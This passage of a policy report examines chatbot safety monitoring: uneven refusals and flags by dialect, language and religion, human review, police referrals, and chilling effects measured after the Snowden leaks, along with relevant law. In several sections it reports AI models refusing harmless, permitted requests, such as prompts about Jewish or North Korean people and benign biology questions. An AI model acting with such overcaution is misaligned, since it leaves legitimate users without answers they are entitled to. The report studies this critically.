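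OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that scores text for developers, had the opposite bias. It flagged 30% of the toxic requests in standard English, 27% in African American English and 25% in Jamaican English. This gap is much smaller than the first filter's, and it means the tool would miss more of the toxic requests written in dialect. Kim and colleagues could largely remove the first filter's bias by training it on equal amounts of each dialect, which would not require a company to know any user's race.

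Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how two openly available models respond when users say they are Black and when users write in African American English. They asked the models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Google's Gemma 3 failed to answer 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. Writing the instruction in African American English nearly removed the difference. The Chinese model Qwen 3 never refused.

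That result is weaker evidence about safety filters than it appears. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to answer were explicit refusals, and the user who claimed to be white received the most, 15. The other 1,705 failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The stated identity clearly affected the model's output, but perhaps by interfering with how it processed the prompt rather than by triggering a safety response.

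### Language

Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, the company whose product Tuzhykov audited, but they used public tests and did not evaluate Tuteliq's product. The next table gives some results for two guard models, language models that developers use to screen requests to a chatbot. The harmful cases were hateful but contained no slurs or insults, and the harmless ones were deliberately hard to classify, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

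| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Neither model wrongly flagged Hindi more often than English. The models mostly failed to understand Hindi speakers, who would appear to be the best treated if judged by false positives alone. A model that misses this much hate speech might also miss a real threat in Hindi. The false-positive rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary chats, because the cases were so hard and neither model was built to moderate hate speech.

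False alarms can also depend on how people write a language. Many Arabic speakers type in Latin letters and numerals, a style called Arabizi, and its effect differs between models. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 refused 16% of harmless borderline requests in standard Arabic, but 50% in Arabizi. Another model, Fanar, refused slightly fewer harmless requests in Arabizi than in standard Arabic (3.3% versus 5.8%), but it also refused far fewer harmful ones (44% versus 93%). Tuzhykov's finding of a higher rate for Ukrainian than English is uncertain, because the margins of error overlap.

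The best evidence from a system in live use comes from social media. In 2022 the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of how the company had moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and its software had detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR found unintended bias that affected Palestinian users, but no intentional bias.

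An AI company could make the same mistake by building its violence classifier first for the languages in which it expects terrorism. Speakers of those languages would get more flags, both correct and mistaken, and attackers who wrote in other languages would be more likely to go undetected.

### Religion and nationality

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. The stated reason for one refusal was that an answer might seem discriminatory. Such a refusal is a mistaken attempt to protect the group, but it still leaves a Jewish user asking about Jewish history without an answer.

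This result differs from the one in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models to write harmful text about various groups. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican or Jewish. Those uneven refusals mean that some groups get less protection from abuse, not that the models refuse requests from users in those groups more often.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts about Americans and North Koreans, many of whom had a mental health condition. When asked how it would feel about something such as renting a room to the person, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what should be done for the person, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral, two other small models, refused none.

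Some tests detect no bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) gave language models applications that differed in the applicant's name and detected no differences in the models' decisions by demographic group, though it could have missed small ones. But the decisions did change with the wording of the question and the order of the options, so a result from one set of prompts could disappear or reverse with another.

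For violence by individuals, all of this makes uneven flagging likely, but it doesn't show which groups would be wrongly flagged most often. Much everyday speech uses violent words harmlessly, and a classifier that has seen few examples of a community's jokes, songs or insults is less likely to recognize them as harmless. A long conversation might provide context that corrects the mistake, or it might give the classifier more sentences to misread.

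For CBRN weapons, a filter that screens only technical content could burden one group more than others even if it classifies the content correctly. If students from one country are more likely to study nuclear engineering, the filter will block more of their requests, even if it has no information about their nationality. This is disparate impact, though for most of these students the harm would be a blocked answer. The harm would be much worse if a reviewer then treated a student's nationality as evidence of intent.

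### Human review

Human reviewers may correct the software's mistakes or repeat them. The experiment in which labelers learned a tweet's dialect suggests that the right context helps. But Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study in which labelers with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. BSR found that Meta may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Even reviewers who understand the dialect can find it hard to tell a threat from a joke.

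School threat assessment is the closest comparison for decisions about violence. Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2018) studied 1,836 students whom Virginia schools had assessed after a threat. They found no significant differences between Black, Hispanic and white students in suspensions, transfers or legal action. The best predictors of these outcomes were whether the student had a weapon and whether the team judged the threat to be serious.

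This is encouraging, because American schools have often disciplined Black students more harshly than white ones. A structured process that focuses on facts may leave less room for prejudice. An AI company can copy the structure, but its reviewers usually lack such facts and must rely more on how the words sound.

Equal treatment after an assessment also doesn't mean that schools assess the right students. If a school assesses 100 students from one group and 300 from another of the same size, and suspends 10% of those assessed in each, it suspends 10 students from the first group and 30 from the second. Searchlight New Mexico, a news organization, reported in 2019 that students in special education were more than half of those assessed in Albuquerque, but less than a fifth of all students. Some students in special education may have made more threats, or staff may have mistaken outbursts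 caused by a disability for threats.

The same could happen with chatbots. A person with psychosis may describe enemies, weapons and revenge in detail without planning anything, and an autistic user may return to one violent subject for months out of interest. Both could look like fixation to a reviewer who can see only the chat.

### The police response

Even if a company made mistakes equally often for every group, the same mistake could harm some people more than others. Someone in a mental health crisis may not understand a police officer's orders, or may want to die. In the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, roughly one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness.

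Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man in Florida, had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. According to Rolling Stone and the New York Times, he came to believe that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. He wrote to the chatbot about taking revenge on the company's executives. In April 2025, Taylor hit his father, who called the police, then called again to warn them that his son was mentally ill and ask them to bring non-lethal weapons. Taylor ran at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

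Taylor's death shows how badly a police visit can go even when the caller knows the person and explains the illness. OpenAI did not refer him to the police, so his death does not show that referrals kill people. But a company that referred a user over similar messages would probably know less than Taylor's father did, and might not be able to tell the police that the user was ill.

OpenAI refers people to hotlines if they threaten only themselves, which avoids some of this danger. This doesn't help suicidal people who also threaten others. A company can't simply exempt them, because many of the mass shooters who revealed their intent beforehand had been suicidal.

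The threshold rule from earlier can account for the extra risk. If a wrongful visit does twice as much harm to a person in crisis, someone who would otherwise accept ten wrongful visits for each correct one should accept only five, which raises the threshold from 9% to about 17%. Sending a mental health worker with the officers could lower the threshold again by making the visit safer.

Race may also matter at this stage, but the evidence is mixed. Roland Fryer, an economist, found in 2016 that American police used lower-level force more often against Black and Hispanic people, but he found no racial difference in shootings after accounting for the circumstances. Other researchers object that police records cover only the people officers chose to stop. Neither finding applies directly to referrals, because a company rather than an officer picks the person.

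### Measured and inferred links

| Link in the chain | Where researchers have tested it | Tested on chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse harmless requests unevenly | Mostly small, openly available models | Yes |
| Safety filters misread some dialects and languages | Image requests, hate speech and social media | Partly |
| Weapons classifiers wrongly flag some groups more | No published test | No, inferred |
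| Company reviewers treat groups differently | Content labelers and school staff | No, inferred |
| Referrals are more dangerous for some people | Police encounters in general | No, inferred |

The first two links are also weaker evidence about flags than they look, because a refusal is not the same as a flag and most of the tests used models much less capable than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

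### Auditing without asking for race or religion

A company could test its weapons classifiers for bias without knowing anything about its users, by writing pairs of harmless messages that differ only in dialect, language or a stated identity and comparing how often the software flags each version. One pair might be a hunter's question about ammunition in standard and in Chicano English, and another a request for help with chemistry homework from a student who mentions going to church or to a mosque. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers write or check the messages, because translated text doesn't read the way people talk. The audit also needs dangerous messages, because a filter that can't tell them from harmless ones could still flag both versions of each pair equally often.

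Small audits can find gaps that don't exist. If a system made mistakes on 10% of cases in each of ten languages, and auditors tried 100 cases per language, the best and worst languages would still differ by about nine percentage points by chance. Detecting one language with an error rate of 20% takes about 200 cases per language, or about 800 if its error rate is 15%. A company would need roughly 8,000 harmless messages per group to reliably tell apart false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the rates in the worked example. Testing with deliberately hard messages reveals a bias with fewer cases, but exaggerates how often ordinary users would encounter it.

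The auditors must also decide whether to count refusals. Many bias tests leave them out and examine only the answers. Kashif and colleagues found that this hid the gap between North Koreans and Americans. They also found that running the refusals through the scoring software generally made bias against the group that Llama refused more often look smaller. Twenty refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the original search did not recognize, and missing them would have lowered one of the measured ratios from 1.76 to 1.15. A company should therefore report flags and refusals as separate outcomes.

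Invented messages can't show how many real people a bias affects. To estimate that, a company could compare flags, dismissals and successful appeals by language or writing system, which it can identify from the text. If reviewers dismissed a much larger share of flags in Arabic than in English, the software would probably be less precise in Arabic. A second reviewer who speaks the dialect could judge a random sample without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

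Disparities by race and religion are harder to measure. American regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and neighborhoods, but a chatbot company may not know either, and names don't reliably indicate religion. The company could instead invite users to take a survey run by an outside organization, which would match the answers to flags and publish only totals. Volunteers may differ from other users, and the survey could measure only common events. Referrals are so rare that a survey of a million users would probably include none. Auditors would have to examine each referral individually.

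Such a survey poses a serious privacy risk, because a file linking religion to flags would include a list of Muslims whom a company's software had flagged as possibly dangerous. A government could demand the file or a hacker could steal it. Software that labels each user's dialect would create a rough record of race even if nobody had asked for one. The outside organization could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by holding the answers separately and deleting them after counting. The people with the most reason to fear wrongful flags may also be the least willing to take part. The tests with invented messages carry none of this privacy risk, so a company has little excuse for not running them and publishing the results.

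## Does monitoring stop people asking legitimate questions?

Monitoring does stop some people from asking legitimate questions, though it is uncertain how often. The chatbot may refuse the question, the company may have banned the person who would have asked it, or that person may keep quiet for fear of being watched. This last problem, the chilling effect, is the hardest to measure because companies can count their refusals and bans but not the questions people never type. The best-known studies found that reading about sensitive subjects on Wikipedia and searching for them on Google fell by roughly 5% to 30% after the Snowden leaks of 2013. The larger figures are probably exaggerated, and other events may explain part of the drop.

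### Refused questions

People whose work sounds dangerous are the most likely to get a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1% of plainly harmless biology prompts, so a biologist who asked it 20 such questions a day would get a refusal about once a week. Many of a biologist's questions are dual-use, and the model presumably refuses those more often.

How much people lose by going without an answer depends on their job. A novelist can make up a bomb recipe, and readers are safer if the book doesn't contain a real one. A chemist needs accurate information about a reaction. A journalist who wants to know whether a leaked document describes a workable weapon also needs a correct answer, and without one may print a false alarm or miss a real story.

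Security researchers have a similar problem, because code that proves a flaw exists can also exploit it. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity so that the company's safeguards interfere less with their work.

### Vetted access

Similar arrangements exist for biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme that gives vetted customers in fields such as biodefense and the life sciences a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic also exempts some users from its CBRN classifiers.

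These programmes probably favor people who belong to an established institution, because an institution is much easier to vet than a person. A drug company has a safety office, a legal address and a reputation to lose. A graduate student might get access through a supervisor's laboratory, but an undergraduate or a retired scientist working alone has little evidence to offer a reviewer. A researcher in a poorer country may work at an institute that a reviewer in California has never heard of, or live where the AI company offers no service. These barriers could exclude some of the people with the best reasons to ask, such as scientists who work close to Ebola outbreaks.

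Vetting also can't prove that someone is safe. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, came from a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who would have passed almost any credential check.

The threshold rule from earlier offers a better argument for vetted access. For a student, who loses only a little time, the threshold for blocking an answer was one in a million, and no background check could show that the risk is that low. But if a refusal harms a vaccine researcher 1,000 times as much, the threshold rises to about one in 1,000, and a company might reasonably believe that a vetted scientist poses less risk than that. The same argument applies to an unaffiliated researcher whose work is just as valuable, except that the company has no easy way to find out.

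### Past mass attacks

Credentials don't exempt users from the limits that OpenAI announced in October 2026, which apply whatever the user's reason for asking. ChatGPT will withhold details of the weapons used in past mass attacks. It will also restrict reconstructions of those attacks and detailed comparisons of how much harm they did. According to Bot Mutiny, it will restrict these even when other websites carry the same information.

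Research on preventing attacks often depends on these facts. Peterson and colleagues selected shootings to study by the number of people killed. Finding out whether a waiting period for handguns would have stopped past shooters requires knowing how they got their guns.

A historian with a university library can still get this information from court records and official inquiries, so the limits mainly slow the historian down. They are harder on a student, or on a local reporter who has an hour to check whether a politician's comparison of two attacks is right.

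OpenAI has a reasonable motive for giving vaguer answers, because some attackers study previous attackers, and identifying with them is one of the warning behaviors described earlier. But far more people read about attacks than commit them, so nearly everyone who gets a vaguer answer will be harmless.

One advantage of refusing everybody instead of judging intent is that nobody accuses the historian of anything or asks them to prove who they are, though they get a less useful answer. OpenAI wrote in April that people may discuss violence in fictional, historical, political or personal ways, and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize the difference. Under the October limits, ChatGPT no longer needs to make that distinction for questions about past attacks, which removes one source of mistakes.

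Other measures in the same announcement do depend on judging the user. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously if recent chats contain warning signs, which OpenAI has not defined. The software that ends chats over a fixation on violence could also misjudge a historian who spent a month researching the Columbine shooting for a book, because it has no access to the contract that would confirm the purpose.

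Adults whom OpenAI's software mistakes for teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons. They can correct the mistake through Persona, an age-verification company, but people who already worry about being watched may prefer to go without the information. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gives no figure for how many adults it misclassifies.

### Lost accounts

A banned user can't ask any more questions, including ones unrelated to weapons. A novelist might lose a year of character notes because of one chapter. Researchers who test a chatbot with invented threats, another typical false positive that Tim Marple described, risk a ban because a good test has to look like a real threat.

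The published totals don't separate novelists or scientists from the millions of other banned users, so it isn't possible to say how often this happens. A ban can also discourage people who keep their accounts. If one member of a laboratory loses access after asking about toxins, the others have a good reason to avoid the subject, whether or not the ban was a mistake.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

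In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) asked whether the news made people less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia.

Penney, a legal scholar, studied 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". He used the list only to choose subjects that might make readers nervous, and didn't assume they knew about it. The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

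Penney also asked 415 people online how sensitive the subjects were. Among other questions, he asked them to rate how likely they would be to avoid a subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62, higher than for his other questions. Penney took this as a sign of possible chilling, but it is on the unlikely side of the midpoint, 3.

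The study used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. In simplified form, Penney's model was

monthly views = baseline + a × month + b × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + c × months since the leaks

Here a is the trend before the leaks, b is the sudden change in June 2013, and c is the change in the trend afterwards. If the leaks frightened readers, b should be negative, and if the fear grew, c should be negative too.

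Across all 48 articles, views fell suddenly by 995,085, more than 30% of May's total. But wars in Gaza had drawn many readers to the article on Hamas, which received 1.2 million views in July 2014 alone. Without that article, the sudden drop was about 24%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a fall of about 26,000. The next table compares this with other groups of articles.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
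|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism, among those rated most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Penney argued that the terrorism articles lost about ten percentage points more than Wikipedia as a whole, and that the leaks had no significant effect on the less sensitive groups. This evidence is less conclusive than it sounds, because the 30 terrorism articles fell by only seven points more than the domestic security articles. One drop can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could be due to chance.

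When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the gap between those two groups grew to 18 points. The gap with the infrastructure articles was 24 points. Estimates of the chilling effect therefore range from 7 to 24 points, depending on the comparison and the statistical method.

### Did the leaks cause the drop?

Penney later gave evidence for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in a lawsuit against the NSA. The US government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine his work. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), Salzberg objected mainly to the timing. Combined views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and fell in May, before the leaks. Interest in terrorism would have faded after the bombing even without Snowden's leaks.

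The bombing could distort the model's estimate. A burst of readers in April raises the end of the earlier trend line, so the model predicts unusually high traffic in June. When traffic returns to normal, the difference looks like a sudden drop.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) pointed out that four articles Salzberg had singled out (Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan) were among the least sensitive in the survey. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until the leaks and then fell, as his theory predicted. He is right that a general article on Nigeria is a poor test of fear. But the four articles he preferred are all about bombs or a bomb ingredient, so they are also the ones the Boston attack was most likely to affect.

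The ammonium nitrate article is an especially bad example. It had 138,363 views in April 2013, nearly three times the average of the months on either side. Two days after the Boston bombing, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, and killed 15 people, which probably explains most of the extra views. Penney replaced the April figure with the average of March and May. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that researchers should replace an extreme value only if it is an error, and these views were real.

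Salzberg also found that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly views before May 2013. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack in 2012 could have given an article its busiest month even if the leaks later frightened away some of its regular readers. Another objection, that half of the monthly totals fell outside the 95% confidence band on Penney's graph, is mistaken because such a band usually describes uncertainty about the trend line, and individual months can vary much more.

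His point about the seasons is stronger. A Wikimedia employee testified that readership tends to dip in summer, when schools are closed, and the leaks came in June. Penney's model did not adjust for the time of year. The summer dip might explain much of the 15% fall across Wikipedia, but it would not explain why readership of the terrorism articles fell further, unless students read them more than other articles.

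The growth of smartphones matters mainly for Penney's claim of a lasting effect. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an otherwise admiring review in The Signpost, pointed out that his figures for the terrorism articles covered only desktop computers. Mobile phones grew from about 12% of Wikipedia's traffic to 32% during the study. If total reading had stayed the same, desktop views would have fallen by about 23% even if nobody avoided the articles. This shift took more than two and a half years, so it can't explain a sudden drop in one month, but it could easily turn a rising trend into a falling one. After roughly adjusting for mobile readers, Salzberg found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at least as high as in 2012 to 2014.

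Penney also tested models that put the change in March, April or May, and concluded that June fitted best. But each model allowed only one change, and none tested the key question of whether news events and the school calendar together explained the data better than the leaks did.

An interrupted time series can support a causal claim if nothing else changed readers' interest at about the same time, or if a comparison group experienced the same other changes. Neither condition holds very well here. It is still plausible that the leaks put some people off reading about bombs in the summer of 2013, but the evidence for a permanent effect is poor.

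Even a real drop wouldn't prove that people stayed uninformed. Penney acknowledges that he couldn't tell whether they had read the same material elsewhere.

### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker had already looked for a similar effect in 282 Google search terms across eleven countries. According to Priceonomics, some terms came from the Homeland Security list and about 50 were fairly neutral. Other people rated each term's sensitivity so that the researchers could compare changes in alarming searches with changes in ordinary ones.

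Penney gives their result as a 5% drop in privacy-sensitive searches. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the change small but definite. It described the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as "a wild exaggeration". Searches that might interest the government fell only in the United States. People in other countries cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", but Americans did not.

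The American pattern fits a fear of the government better than a general worry about privacy. The lack of an effect abroad is odd, since foreigners were the surveillance programme's official targets, but they may have had less reason to expect the FBI to question them.

Google Trends, which supplied the data, reports each term's share of all searches, not the number of searches. If total searches grew by 5% because more people looked up football scores, a term's share would fall by about 5% even if just as many people searched for it. The neutral terms help to rule this out, because their shares should fall too. The data also don't show whether people moved to another search engine, and they end in 2013, too soon to detect a lasting change.

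Salzberg reports that when a later version of the paper accounted for more factors, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. He was working for the side that wanted this result, but his point is a fair reason for caution. Another study, by Sören Preibusch, used Bing data and found that people changed their behavior after the leaks but soon went back to normal.

Surveys produce higher figures. In late 2013, PEN America, a writers' organization, asked more than 500 American writers how they had reacted to government surveillance. About one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject, and about the same share said they had avoided searches or websites that might look suspicious. Worried writers may have been more likely to reply, and people don't always report their own behavior accurately. Still, an average across all internet users could easily hide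 a much larger effect on the few who need to research violence for their work.

### Would people hide more from a chatbot?

The effect could well be stronger for chatbots than for Wikipedia. Wikipedia readers usually don't sign in, and the NSA never announced that it would read their page views. ChatGPT users often have accounts in their own names, and OpenAI says that staff may read flagged chats and call the police.

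Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected reactions to the blog post in which OpenAI disclosed the practice. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defense lawyers, who often write about crimes and have to keep their clients' secrets. Al-Sibai added that the policy seemed to contradict OpenAI's chief executive, who had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. The reactions came from people angry enough to post them, so they don't show how many users have changed what they ask.

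Penney's explanation for the Wikipedia drop may also apply more strongly to chatbots. Nobody seemed to be facing prosecution for reading an encyclopedia, so he thought readers were more afraid of being labeled criminal or deviant than of being prosecuted. Chatbot users have both fears, and the fear of arrest is more reasonable now that police have arrested people over their chats.

On the other hand, people often say they care about privacy but behave as if they don't, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Someone who is upset late at night may not be thinking about OpenAI's referral policy.

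Even a small deterrent effect would involve many people. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had a harmless question about weapons or violence each week, and 5% of those people decided not to ask, 450,000 questions would go unasked every week, compared with a few hundred referrals in a quarter. Most of these people would lose very little, and a wrongful referral does far more harm to the person involved. But judging the harm of monitoring only by wrongful referrals would leave out nearly everyone it affects.

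The company's error figures would even improve slightly. In the earlier example, the software flagged 900 attackers and about 900,000 harmless people. If 5% of those harmless people stopped asking, precision would rise from 0.100% to 0.105%, although the software had not improved.

AI companies could measure whether monitoring deters legitimate questions more reliably than Penney could. OpenAI could show a randomly chosen group of users a clear notice about human review and referrals, then compare how often that group and other users asked ordinary questions about history, hunting or chemistry. News events and school holidays would affect both groups equally. Staff could do this using only totals, without reading individual chats.

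### Three mistaken suspicions

People also learn what is safe to ask from stories about others who got into trouble. Three well-known cases began when somebody became suspicious of lawful activity, and software did not raise the alarm in any of them.

Steven Kurtz was an art professor in Buffalo, New York, who used harmless bacteria in exhibits about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died of heart failure in her sleep, and he called the emergency services. Police noticed his laboratory equipment and called the FBI, whose agents detained him and searched the house in protective suits. Tests soon showed that the bacteria posed no danger. Prosecutors then charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained about $256 worth of bacteria through Robert Ferrell, a geneticist. A judge threw out the charges in 2008. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

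Rizwaan Sabir was a master's student at the University of Nottingham who studied al-Qaeda. In 2008 he downloaded a document known as the Al Qaeda Training Manual from a US government website and sent it to Hicham Yezza, a friend on the university's staff. After a colleague found it on Yezza's computer, the university called the police, who arrested both men under terrorism law. The police held Sabir for about six days before releasing him without charge, and in 2011 they paid him £20,000 to settle his claim.

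Michele Catalano, a writer on Long Island, New York, described in August 2013 how armed investigators had come to her home and asked her husband about bombs and pressure cookers. She had searched online for pressure cookers and he had searched for backpacks, a few months after the Boston bombers used both. She assumed somebody had been watching the family's searches. The police later said that her husband's former employer had reported searches on his old work computer, including "pressure cooker bombs".

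The investigators reportedly told Catalano's husband that they made about 100 such visits a week and that 99 came to nothing. If so, their precision was about 1%, lower than that of any of the older programmes described earlier.

Catalano's story spread widely before the police gave their explanation, and it seemed to prove that Google searches could lead to a police visit. So even surveillance that never took place can have a chilling effect. The fake message about an Anthropic ban and police report could frighten Claude users in the same way.

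A chatbot company might have handled Kurtz and Sabir differently, because Kurtz could have explained his exhibits and a reviewer could have confirmed in minutes that Sabir's manual was on a government website. But people at the scene could have checked those facts too, and having an innocent explanation didn't protect either man. Kurtz's prosecution continued for years after the original suspicion had proved unfounded.

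### The case for some deterrence

Monitoring is meant to deter some questions. If a man who wants to poison his neighbor decides not to ask ChatGPT how, the monitoring has worked, but his unasked question looks the same in the statistics as a legitimate one. We therefore can't tell from a drop in weapons questions alone whether monitoring has done more harm or good. The base rate suggests that nearly all of the missing questions would have been harmless, but preventing one attack could be worth losing many of them.

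Peterson and colleagues concluded that leakage is often a cry for help. If so, deterrence can also backfire. A troubled person who stops confiding in a chatbot may turn to a friend, or may tell nobody. If they tell nobody, the company gets no warning and nobody has a chance to talk them out of violence.

Defenders of the limits can also point out that much of the information is still available elsewhere. This is a good answer to a historian who complains about vague replies, but a weaker defense of the limits themselves, because attackers can find the information elsewhere too. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot gathers scattered facts in seconds, and that even a small delay may discourage an impulsive person. That may be true, but the historian then faces the same delay. The argument for blocking is stronger for CBRN weapons, because the difficult part is often putting the pieces together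 correctly, and a capable model would help with that.

Visible safeguards might even encourage some people to ask. A chemistry teacher who knows that questions about explosives are fine, and that a trained person checks any flag before a ban, has less to fear than one who has only heard rumors. Parents and employers may also be more willing to allow a chatbot that they believe has limits. If so, much of the chilling effect comes from uncertainty about the rules, and a company could frighten fewer harmless users, without monitoring any less, by explaining clearly what leads to a referral.

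Some of the pressure for monitoring comes from the public. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech organization, told the angry users Al-Sibai wrote about that OpenAI's policy was the predictable result of blaming and suing the company over what unwell people had done. He has a point, but people who want a chatbot to stop encouraging delusions haven't necessarily agreed to let its maker call the police.

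## Which rules and safeguards would reduce wrongful reports, and at what cost?

The most promising safeguards give someone more facts before armed officers go to a user's home. Sending the police the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages costs little and could reduce both wrongful reports and missed attackers. A specialist team that can check police and health records might do more, but it would cost more and raise harder privacy questions. Heavier penalties for companies that fail to report users would probably produce more wrongful reports, and might lead the police to reach fewer attackers. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from banks, therapists and the police.

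### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, a company may usually tell the police about a dangerous user but doesn't have to. The Stored Communications Act bars many online services from giving the government the contents of users' messages without a legal demand. One exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), applies if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The belief doesn't have to be correct, so a company can lawfully report a user whose crime novel it honestly mistakes for a murder plot.

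Congress passed the Act in 1986, and it is not clear how far it covers chatbots. Where it applies, the exception lets a company disclose only messages related to the emergency, and only to a government body. The company would need another legal basis, such as the user's consent, to warn the intended victim directly or to ask a private charity about a named user.

Therapists have a stricter duty. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who found Poddar rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim if they realize, or should realize, that a patient poses a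 serious danger to someone. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to disclose threats without requiring it, and four recognize neither.

Lior, a law professor, thinks the duty could be easier to impose on AI companies because they don't owe users the strict confidentiality that therapists owe patients. That removes one objection to disclosure, but it doesn't help a company recognize danger. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and has dozens of patients, while an AI company has hundreds of millions of users. Many violent chats also name nobody, whereas Poddar's victim was identifiable.

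Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, has wondered whether a therapist's duty might be appropriate when someone uses a chatbot in place of a therapist. These users may well confide real plans, but they may also confide violent thoughts they don't intend to act on, as people do in therapy. A company would therefore have to be especially careful with them.

A legal duty to scan could also change how courts treat the evidence. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, not by private companies acting on their own, so OpenAI needs no warrant if it chooses to scan its users' chats. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches, partly because federal rules encouraged them. If Congress required AI companies to scan for violent intent,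 defendants could argue that every scan was a government search without a warrant. Congress requires companies to report child abuse images they find, but not to look for them.

Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant to read what a company reports. In United States v. Wilson (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where the Wilson ruling applies, a company that refers a user based on software alone may be sending messages that police can't read without a warrant, unless an emergency excuses them.

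Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The service must also provide all the relevant information it has. The crime need only be likely, not imminent, so the threshold is lower than the one OpenAI describes. It is uncertain whether the duty covers chatbots, because the Act defines hosting as storing information that users supply, at their request. A saved conversation arguably fits that definition, but an answer the model has just generated fits less well. The Act also bars any general obligation to monitor, so Article 18 applies only to what a company already knows.

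Canada is considering a weaker rule in Bill C-34. The first-reading text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, then direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The chatbot provisions do not require anyone to tell the police, although later regulations could add measures for these situations. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left on December 5 and would turn to amendments in the new year.

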